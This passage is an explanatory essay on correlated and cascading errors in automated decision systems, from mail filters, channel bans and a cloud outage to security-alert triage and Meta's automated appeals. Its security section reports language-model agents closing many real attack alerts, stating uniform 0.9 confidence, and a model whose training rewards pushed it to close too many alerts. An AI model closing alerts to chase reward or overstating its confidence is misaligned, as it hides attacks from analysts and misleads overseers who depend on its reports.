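Mail filters offer the closest comparison between faults in written rules and faults in learned models. From 22:35 UTC on 10 February 2025 until 11:00 the next morning, a faulty rule at the mail security company Proofpoint classified every incoming email that contained a web address as phishing (Proofpoint, 2025). Such a night would hardly change a filter's average accuracy over the year, but a customer whose invoices all contained a link received none of them that night.

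Proofpoint's system also flagged a link's domain once it had taken action against the same message more than ten times. This second step was a cascade, because the wrong quarantines served as evidence against the domain. Deleting the bad rule removes the original fault, but someone must also find and clear the wrongly flagged domains.

A year later, Microsoft had a similar but slower failure. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), a service alert, attributes the quarantining of legitimate mail in Exchange Online, the company's mail service for organisations, to an updated rule about web addresses that was meant to catch more sophisticated phishing. The incident lasted from 5 to 12 February, and Microsoft eventually delivered the quarantined messages. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that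 the addresses themselves were incorrectly marked. One wrong entry for an address affects every message that links to it, which explains how the errors multiplied.

Learned models can fail in the same way without a conventional bug. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that Exchange Online flagged legitimate emails from Adobe as spam for about 50 hours in April 2025. Microsoft said its machine learning model had flagged them because they were too similar to spam. The day after this incident ended, a model began marking messages from Gmail accounts as spam. Borncity's *Exchange Online* (2025) dates the repair to early May.

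A model gives similar scores to similar inputs, which lets it classify messages it has never seen. But a company's emails share the same layout and links, so if the model is wrong about one, it is probably wrong about most. The formula's single value for *r* is therefore a simplification, because errors on two Adobe emails are strongly correlated, while errors on an Adobe email and a private letter may be almost uncorrelated. During those 50 hours, the filter could have scored very well across all mail and still been useless to Adobe's customers.

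### Separate models, similar errors

The protection gained by adding a second classifier from a different vendor depends almost entirely on how often it fails where the first has failed. The upload platform from the earlier example wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless pictures a day. Suppose it now removes a picture only if a second classifier, with the same false positive rate of 0.1%, flags it too. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, about 10 wrong removals a day remain. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, 5,000 remain. The second classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show how many errors the two share.

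The best evidence on errors shared between models comes from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

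In the larger group of models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group it was 60%, against 33%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

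These percentages are easy to misapply to a backup classifier because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two classifiers that answer only "harmful" or "harmless" always agree when both are wrong, since each has only one possible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, which could lead good models to make the same mistake without sharing a defect.

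Other studies measured joint failure more directly. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. If each model had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, the chance of all 37 missing a given question would have been less than one in 100 billion. Some of these questions may have been very hard, but even so, no model gave a right answer that could have corrected the others.

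More recent models also tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote. These results are for exam questions, and two commercial spam filters or image classifiers could share more or fewer errors. A company can measure the overlap by running both on the same labelled cases and counting the cases both get wrong.

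When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, the result is called "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

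If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to choose has to take the algorithm's second choice, even if the algorithm ranked that person far too high. A separate evaluation would give the firm another chance to find someone better. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than they would with human evaluators. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the first choice in each ranking is on average better than the second choice in that ranking. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when its competitor chooses less accurately.

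The loss can be small. In an example with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give cases in which a shared ranking makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems "to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

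Kim and colleagues tested the idea with real résumés in a simulated job market. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike, so more variety was not always better. Among the arrangements with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model.

The theorem assumes that firms compete for the same candidates, so it does not apply directly to spam filters or account bans. Two mail providers, for example, can both accept the same message. The consequences for a person the model misjudges apply more easily to these systems. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20%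 got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so the figure is not an error rate. But an applicant one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get a different answer elsewhere than the number of firms suggests, and the same would be true of a customer screened by several banks with similar fraud models.

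## Wrong actions that cause further wrong actions

Proofpoint's wrong quarantines led its filter to flag the linked domains. The damage from a cascade like this depends on how many further wrong actions each wrong action causes.

One wrong action can lead to others in several ways. A platform may penalise accounts for their ties to an account it has closed. An action may change the data that the classifier sees later. It may also shut off something that other things depend on. The retries, appeals and backlogs that follow may keep a system down after the original cause has gone.

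### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. For wrong actions, *R* is the average number of further wrong actions that each one directly causes. A single wrong action causes *R* more on average, these cause *R*² between them, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

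1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

At *R* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *R* = 0.9 it is 10. When *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The cascade can grow until it runs out of targets, though it may die out early by chance.

Suppose a platform wrongly closes an account with four linked accounts, and its software then has a 0.2 probability of closing each of them. Each of those has four further linked accounts, and so on. *R* is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the expected total is 5 closures, including the first. Most of these cascades are short, and in 41% of cases (0.8 to the fourth power) the first closure causes no others. A few long cascades raise the average, and the standard deviation is about 9. So a company that investigates one wrong closure and finds that it caused no others has learned little about how many the next one will cause.

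The total is very sensitive to *R* when *R* is close to 1:

| Chance of closing each linked account | *R* | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | no limit |

A slightly looser rule for linking accounts makes the damage in the third row five times that in the second. Testing decisions one at a time would show almost no difference between the two rules.

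In the formula, every closed account leads to four new ones, but real links often lead back to the same few accounts. If the five accounts belong to one family and have no ties outside it, the expected total at the same 20% chance is only about 2.3. The formula also gives a closed hobby account the same weight as a closed business account, and it leaves out time. If the software waits a week after a closure before looking for linked accounts, staff may be able to reinstate the first account before it does, which they can't do if it looks within seconds. A longer delay loosens the coupling, which is one way to lower *R*.

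### Accounts closed for their ties

Platforms have good reason to look beyond a single account, because someone who loses one can often open another in minutes. On YouTube, the owner of a terminated channel may not use, own or create any other channel. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* (2025) adds that the ban extends to channels that feature the owner repeatedly or prominently, and that YouTube uses both automation and people to find and terminate related channels.

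In early November 2025, this practice affected Enderman, a YouTuber who makes videos about Windows. According to *YouTube AI Removes Tech Channel with 350,000 Subscribers Without Review*, YouTube terminated his second channel and, within days, his main one. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the email about the second channel cited a connection to a channel with copyright strikes. Enderman said he had nothing to do with that channel, which was Japanese.

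Other owners had the same experience. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* names Scrachit Gaming, a channel with about 402,000 subscribers. Its owner said YouTube had linked it to the same Japanese channel. YouTube restored Scrachit Gaming after investigating, and Enderman's channels also came back.

This looks like a shared fault combined with a cascade. One mistake about the Japanese channel, or about how to recognise its owner, could explain why several unrelated YouTubers lost their channels together. Enderman's main channel is different because it did have the same owner as his second one. If YouTube closed it for that reason, it extended a wrong penalty through a correct link. If YouTube tied both channels directly to the Japanese one, the original mistake explains all the closures. The published accounts do not show which happened.

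Each link adds a chance of error. Suppose 95% of a platform's original bans and 95% of the links it finds are correct. If the errors are independent, a ban based on one link is justified about 90% of the time, and a ban based on two links in a row about 86% of the time. YouTube says that it uses automation only when its systems have "a high degree of confidence that content is violative". A system can meet that standard for a video and still be wrong about whether two channels have the same owner.

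Nobody outside YouTube knows how much of this was automatic. Enderman blamed AI alone, while SlashGear said it was unclear whether a person had evaluated the channel. On 13 November, YouTube said it had reviewed hundreds of complaints on social media, upheld the vast majority of the terminations and found no bugs. Many of those cases concerned spam, so the review gives no error rate for linked channels. Wrong links could also occur without a bug, since a classifier can make mistakes while working as designed.

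A wrong link can also make the penalty harder to escape. Madhyamam describes a notice that barred an owner from creating a new channel unless YouTube restored the linked one. An owner with no connection to the linked channel would then depend on a stranger's appeal. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* found that YouTube reinstated some channels, mostly in spam cases, after posts on X drew attention to them. Owners with few followers may have less chance of stopping a chain of wrong actions that way.

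### Actions that return as evidence

A wrong action can also feed back into the classifier that caused it. Suppose the upload platform's classifier uses an account's earlier strikes as a feature, and each strike adds 0.02 to the score of later pictures. The beach photograph scored 0.91, just above the threshold of 0.9, and its owner received a strike. The next holiday picture would have scored 0.89, but the strike raises its score to 0.91, so the platform removes it and adds a second strike. The two strikes together raise a third picture's score from 0.87 to 0.91.

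All three pictures are harmless, and only the first would have crossed the threshold by itself. Earlier strikes are still a sensible input to the classifier, since someone who has broken the rules once may well do so again. But the system counts a strike based on the classifier's own prediction as proof that the owner broke the rules, so one error can lead to more. Counting only strikes that a moderator has confirmed would prevent this. Restoring the first picture would not be enough unless the platform also withdrew the strike.

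Retraining creates a slower loop. Suppose the platform receives 1,000 harmless beach pictures in a month and wrongly removes 100. Twenty owners appeal and win. If the company then trains its next model on the month's decisions, 80 beach pictures enter the training data as pornography, because their owners did not object. (Cases that a classifier closed by mistake can mislead a later model in the opposite direction.)

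This teaches the new model to repeat the old one's errors, but it does not necessarily make them more frequent, because the data also contain 920 beach pictures with the right label. The error grows only if something else changes, for instance if people who receive strikes stop posting beach pictures, which leaves fewer harmless examples for the next round. A platform can check for this by having moderators label a random sample of uploads without seeing the classifier's decisions.

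Automated actions can trigger further automated actions by changing conditions in the outside world. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, automated selling helped create the conditions for more automated selling.

### Railway, 19 May 2026

An average *R* can hide the cases that matter most. Most suspended accounts support only their owner's work, but a few support the work of thousands of other people. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud, which rents out computers and storage, wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other people's software. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reports that Railway has 3 million users.

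Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) explains how the failure spread. Railway ran its customers' programs on its own machines, AWS and Google Cloud. The suspension immediately stopped the programs on Google Cloud, along with Railway's dashboard and databases, but the programs on the other machines kept running.

Visitors reach those programs through Railway's edge proxies, which use a routing table to find where each program runs. The proxies got their tables from a control plane hosted at Google and kept temporary copies. When the copies expired, the proxies could no longer find the programs and returned 404 errors. At the worst point, nobody could reach any customer's program in any region, although many programs were still running.

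Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, 19 minutes after Railway's first alarm, but this did not restart the machines or reconnect the disks. The last disks were ready at 23:54, the network came back at about 01:30, and users could open the dashboard again at 02:55. Railway counts the outage as lasting until 06:14, about eight hours, so the suspension made up less than 4% of it.

Another company's safeguard caused some of the delay. Railway relies on GitHub, where developers keep their code, for logins and for building programs. The outage had emptied Railway's caches, so its systems sent GitHub a burst of requests. At 02:47 GitHub began limiting them, which stopped some users from logging in and blocked builds. GitHub's limit may have worked as intended, since the burst was real, but one company's automatic action had still led to another's, and neither company had reason to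 punish Railway.

Railway ran its databases in several Google data centres, and its control plane could survive the loss of several machines, which engineers had tested under live traffic. The suspension disabled all of these redundant systems because they belonged to the same account. InfoQ points out that spreading a service over several regions of one provider gives no protection when the provider suspends the customer. Railway's customers couldn't reach their database backups because the dashboard was down.

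A rule like Cloudflare's "fail stale" might have helped here. If the proxies had kept using expired routes when no new ones were available, they could probably have reached most programs outside Google, at least those that had not moved. Railway decided to remove the dependency, and plans to spread its databases over all three sets of machines and keep Google Cloud only as a backup. Its engineers had known about the general weakness. In a February postmortem quoted by InfoQ, the company blamed earlier outages on "tightly coupled systems with a large blast radius".

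The times in the incident report are slightly inconsistent. Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, after the first alarm at 22:10 and the discovery of the cause at 22:19. They also write that the network kept running for an hour before the routes expired, but their timeline shows routes expiring from 22:35. These discrepancies don't change the order of the main events.

The cause of the suspension is even less clear. Khanduri and De Arkland say it was part of an "automated action" that extended to many accounts, and InfoQ found no public explanation from Google. That action could have come from a learned classifier, a written rule or a faulty batch of commands. If Google wrongly suspended the other accounts as well, there was a shared fault at Google and a separate cascade inside Railway.

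### Overload that outlasts its cause

During the recovery, Railway held back new deployments and released the queue gradually, because a sudden rush could have overwhelmed its systems again. Sometimes such a rush keeps a system down even after the original cause is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced a common framework for these failures, which can look different on the surface.

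Wrong actions usually cause further wrong actions through retries. A program that gets no answer within a set time sends its request again, which is sensible if the fault is brief. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example in which a system that can normally handle 300 queries a second becomes so slow that its clients stop waiting and try again. It then receives 280 original queries and 280 retries a second, and cannot recover even after the first problem is over.

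Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated such a failure. Their server handles an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. They raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned it to 9.5, but the queue was still full ten minutes later.

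This server takes ten seconds to work through a queue of 100 requests, so clients give up just before their turn comes. The server keeps processing the abandoned requests while retries refill the queue. Without retries, the queue would shrink by an average of one request every two seconds and clear in a little over three minutes. When Alvaro and colleagues limited new requests to 8 a second after the spike, the queue cleared quickly.

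In a system like this, *R* depends on the length of the queue. While the queue is short, a request hardly ever causes a retry, but once the wait exceeds nine seconds, most requests do. A test under normal load would therefore give a very low *R* and not reveal the danger.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one lasted over three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests. The researchers often had to rely on their own judgment because the reports left out details. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the survey describes severe cases but can't be used to estimate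 how often a temporary overload becomes permanent.

Companies accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets it support 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Retries are also usually worth having. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), partly written by employees of a large cloud company, credits such mechanisms with preventing or limiting the vast majority of failures.

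In Amazon's outage of October 2025, a wrong automatic action was followed by hours of further failures. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* traces the outage to software that, during a cleanup, deleted DNS records, which computers use to find a service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the database errors from 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM Pacific time. Connection errors in AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, lasted from 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) attributes these connection errors to failing health checks, which are simple classifiers that sort machines into healthy and unhealthy. The times alone do not prove that a loop of wrong actions sustained the outage, since an ordinary backlog can also take hours to clear.

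Rejecting requests is the standard remedy, but it may leave the underlying cause in place. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, attribute these failures to components that each behave sensibly but keep one another from recovering. The client retries to get an answer, and the server works through its queue to shorten it. In their model of a retry storm, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. It can also disappear if the server handles original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting.

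Some metastable failures do not look like overload. In one at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Monitoring that checks only for long queues could miss such a failure.

A support team can get stuck in much the same way as a server. Suppose it can handle 20 cases a day and normally receives 18 appeals. A burst of wrong closures leaves 110 owners waiting. With room for two extra cases a day, the team should catch up in 55 days. But if every waiting owner sends a weekly reminder and staff open each one as a new case, about 16 extra cases arrive every day and the backlog grows.

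The tipping point in this example is 14 waiting owners, whose reminders use up exactly the team's spare time. The team catches up if fewer owners are waiting, but if more are, it falls further behind, even if the company fixed the classifier weeks ago. Adding each reminder to the original appeal removes the loop, much as serving original requests first does for a server.

### Errors passed between AI components

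Many newer systems link several AI components in a chain, with each component's output becoming the next one's input. A wrong score or a badly chosen document can then make every later output wrong, even if the later components work correctly.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, measured how far faults spread in a system of six components, including a document retriever, a language model that writes answers from the documents, and a component that runs tools. They introduced 23 different faults and ran each scenario 100 times. On average, a fault reached 3.8 components. When they added circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated errors, the average fell to 0.4. They caution that the results come from one controlled test system. With only six components, the experiment also cannot show how far an error would travel in a system of 50.

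Paul and Nandy also cite an experiment by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which a single planted error led to widespread failure in groups of AI agents working together. A layer that tracked where information came from raised the rate of successful defence from 32% to 89%.

Other figures come from sorting failures into categories, which helps show what to look for but does not measure how errors spread. Paul and Nandy classified 150 incident reports and found that in 34% of them, a failure grew as it passed through later components. They included only incidents that affected users or triggered an automatic alarm that called out staff, so the 34% is not the chance that an ordinary error will spread. Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose work Paul and Nandy summarise, sorted failures in more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs into 14 types. The annotators agreed well, which supports the categories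 but does not provide an estimate of *R*.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, divide an AI system into layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to the agent's decisions at the top. They hypothesize that failures spread upward more often than downward because the upper layers depend on the lower ones, but they report no measurements to test this.

In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a scheduled job changed the model that a company used to index its documents, but not the matching model that processed users' questions. The search component still returned the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Across the 150 incidents, staff took an average of 12 minutes to detect a crash, but 4.2 days to detect a failure in which the system kept producing plausible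 output.

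## Automatic closure and the errors it hides

Someone who wrongly loses an account usually notices and has a reason to complain, but when a classifier wrongly closes a security alert, there is rarely anyone to notice and report the error. Suppose an attacker logs in to a company's network at night with a stolen password. Security software raises an alert because the login is unusual, but a classifier scores the alert as harmless and closes it. The company's analysts never see the alert, and the attacker has no reason to report the mistake.

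The closure also leaves a misleading record. An analyst who looks into a new night-time login on the same account a month later finds the earlier one marked as harmless, so the new login looks routine.

Companies close alerts automatically because they have too many to read. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for sorting alerts with language models, says they often receive tens of thousands a day, few of them genuine. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) argues that security teams lose money through wasted attention rather than missed attacks. Its design passes on alerts that exceed a confidence limit, requests human help when the software is uncertain, and archives the rest for optional review. Analysts can return to an archived alert once an attack has come to light, but a team that can't keep up with its queue is unlikely to spend much time on optional review.

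### Outcomes that nobody observes

A company can learn whether a closed alert was harmless only if someone examines it. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which a decision about a case determines whether anyone observes its outcome (its "label" in machine learning). *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem for machine learning.

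Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Courts use software to predict whether defendants would miss their hearings or commit crimes if released. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done, so the records show outcomes only for people whom judges released. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses an example closer to a queue of alerts, a child-maltreatment hotline. The agency learns the outcome of a call only if a staff member decided to look into it.

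Suppose a company receives 10,000 security alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Its classifier closes the 9,000 with the lowest scores, and analysts investigate the other 1,000. The closed alerts include 5% of the real ones, which is one every two days, or about 180 a year.

Analysts confirm an average of 9.5 real alerts a day, all of which the classifier forwarded. The company's own records therefore show a detection rate of 100%, although the true rate is 95%. Doctors call this effect verification bias. If only patients with a positive first test get the definitive one, nobody counts the illnesses that the first test missed.

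Retraining can make the error worse. If the company treats every closed alert as harmless, it adds about 180 wrong labels a year to its training data. These are very few among 3.3 million closures, but they may be concentrated in one kind of attack. Suppose employees steal data 200 times a year and the classifier closes 160 of these alerts. The next model is then trained on 160 thefts labelled as harmless and 40 labelled as attacks, and will probably close even more of them. Nobody appeals a closed alert, so these labels don't get the corrections that successful appeals provided in the earlier example of the beach pictures.

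Leaving closed alerts out of the training data avoids the wrong labels, but the new model learns nothing about such alerts. Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving more weight to similar cases that someone did examine. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. A fixed threshold is an extreme case, because if the classifier closes every alert with a score below 0.3, there are no examined alerts in that range to give more weight to.

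Human decision-makers leave fewer cases unlabeled because they disagree, so one may examine a case that another would have dismissed. Where experts consistently agree, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using their agreement to fill in some of the missing labels. A classifier's consistency can't substitute for this agreement, because the classifier applies the same threshold whether it is right or wrong.

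*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates from labels that exist only for examined cases, but only under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases that look alike in the records, whether someone examined a case is unrelated to its true outcome. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being examined. A company can meet both assumptions by having analysts check a random sample of closed alerts.

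### How many closures to check

If the example company randomly checks 1% of closed alerts, it reviews 90 a day. Only one closed alert in 18,000 is real, so the company will find one about every 200 days on average. The chance of finding none in a month is 86%.

A month without a finding is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works. Even if the classifier closed all 10 real alerts every day, the check would still have a 5% chance of finding none of them in 30 days.

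The company can do better by checking more closures or by choosing more carefully which ones to check. Suppose 80% of the wrongly closed alerts are among the 1,000 closures with the highest scores, just below the threshold.

| Closures checked | Checks per day | One real alert found every |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at random | 90 | 200 days |
| 10% at random | 900 | 20 days |
| Only from the 1,000 highest-scoring | 90 | 28 days |
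| Half from those, half from the other 8,000 | 90 | 54 days |

Checking only the highest-scoring closures finds seven times as many real alerts for the same work. But it misses any attack that the classifier confidently scored as harmless, and a shared fault could produce many of those. Splitting the checks between the highest-scoring closures and the rest covers this risk but is less efficient. The company then has to weight its findings, because each alert checked near the threshold represents about 22 closures and each of the others about 178.

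Planted attacks give a faster answer. If the company stages 10 harmless imitations of attacks a day and the classifier closes 5% of them, one wrong closure will appear every two days on average. After 60 days, the company will know the rate to within about two percentage points. However, this rate covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to imitate, and the rate for other kinds can be very different. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a detection system that, in a simulated company, caught 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other types.

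### Language models that close alerts

A language model can search a company's logs and evaluate the results before closing an alert. How often it mistakenly closes real alerts varies greatly between tests.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports one of the better results. Its agent, which uses a language model to investigate incidents, missed 14 of 475 real incidents (2.9%) and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless ones. The paper cites operational data in which human analysts under time pressure typically detect 85–90% of real incidents. But 60% of the test incidents were real, a far larger share than at the example company. There, the same error rates would leave analysts about 2,660 harmless alerts a day and still close more than 100 real ones a year.

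Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found far more wrong closures. They replayed four days of logs from AIT-LDSv2, a public dataset with labelled attacks, and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They tested five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The agents started with only the alert and had to find the surrounding evidence themselves. The agents wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

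Many of these errors followed searches that returned nothing. One agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Closing the alert is still correct most of the time, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five agents, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones.

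Asking an agent to review its own decisions increased the number of errors. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 right ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, that wrongly closed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). One agent investigates and proposes a decision, another challenges it using only the recorded evidence, and a third decides. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before passing one on. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught as many attacks as all three together, though it raised more false alarms. The drop in missed attacks is therefore probably due more to how AIDA gathers evidence than to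 the debate between agents.

Of the alerts that AIDA closed, 99.3% were harmless. When most alerts are harmless, this percentage can be high even if an agent misses many attacks. The best of the five earlier agents missed 40% of the attack alerts, yet about 92% of the alerts it closed were harmless.

The test is limited because two kinds of scanning produced 220 of its 225 attack alerts. Of the other five, AIDA missed all three from another kind of scan and one of the two in which an attacker gained higher privileges, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Other investigations can be harder than sorting alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the best model answered about 82% of questions about security incidents correctly, but got every answer right in only 8 of 25 investigations.

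One scan can set off a hundred alerts, so closing a real alert doesn't always mean missing the attack. Canale therefore counts an attack as erased only if no alert about it remains. In his simulation, language models removed about 90% of the false positives they saw, but also erased 31–44% of the attacks.

The results improved when a fixed policy limited what the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Google's Gemini 4 erased none of the other 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it erased four attacks. The confidence limit protects less than the risk limit because a model's stated confidence can be meaningless. The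 small models that Canale trained gave 0.9 for every answer.

Training can also teach a model to close too many alerts. Canale gave one small model a reward of 1 for closing a harmless alert and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and 0 if it was harmless. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, a threshold far too high for most security teams.

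After this training, the model wrongly closed 43–86% of alerts from types of attack it had not seen before, compared with 36% earlier. Canale suspects the incentive caused this increase but could not test this directly. The penalty for closing an attack would have to be almost 100 times as large for closing an alert to raise the model's expected reward only when the chance of an attack is below 1%. Even that might not be enough, since a fivefold penalty gave mixed results, partly because the training method rescales the rewards. His simulated company had 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, so none of his rates should be taken as a forecast for a real company.

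Security staff seem to have noticed the danger. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The interviewees usually worried about false positives, but as they delegated more to language models, they worried more about missing attacks by relying on the models too much. Most rejected the models for core decisions such as analysing incidents, but they also said competitive pressure left them little choice but to adopt the models.

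### Appeals at Meta

Software that rejects an appeal without human review also closes a case automatically. When the rejection is wrong, the account owner knows about the mistake but may have no other way to report it.

Many users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram complained about this in 2026. A New York Times article that Infobae published in Spanish describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband through accounts with almost a million followers. In March, Meta marked the accounts for deletion for alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. According to the article, AI increasingly decides both which accounts to ban and the outcome of appeals. The article does not make clear whether a person saw Hanson's appeal. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta for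 more information about suspensions and for human review of appeals.

The newspaper asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta replied that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a legitimate reason. It defended the other two bans because hackers had used the accounts to break its rules, but it restored both accounts. Five accounts that journalists picked can't provide an error rate, but the Hansons' case shows that Meta could recognise a mistaken ban that its own appeal process had upheld.

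The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, received similar complaints for its June decision *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). More than 750 public comments met the conditions for submission. Many users wrote that Meta seemed to have made its decisions automatically, even on appeal, and some wrote that it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls this evidence anecdotal but concludes that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and companies to prioritise human review in edge cases.

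The ban in this case was justified because the account had posted threats against a journalist. Meta had been slow to review the threats and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The Oversight Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. It made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the Board's proposals. The article also presents a lack of "meaningful assistance" for banned users as a finding of the Board, but in the decision this is a complaint from the public comments.

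Meta's spokesman defended the use of AI, telling the New York Times that the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and detect 10% more violations. He said older AI tools had banned all five accounts. In the article, Meta did not explain how it calculated these percentages or give an absolute error rate.

Even if the 13% figure is correct, it does not show that the new tools are good at judging appeals. Suppose 1,000 owners appeal against wrong bans and human reviewers reject 10% of them, leaving 100 wrong bans in place. A tool that made 13% fewer mistakes would leave 87 if its errors were independent of the original ones. If it repeated half of the original errors, it would leave at least 500.

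If a company counts a ban as wrong only when an appeal succeeds, rejecting more appeals will lower its measured error rate. This is another example of the selective-labels problem. Meta has not said whether it counts mistakes this way. A blind check of randomly chosen bans, including bans that were never appealed or whose appeals were rejected, would avoid the problem.

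## The argument for acting without waiting

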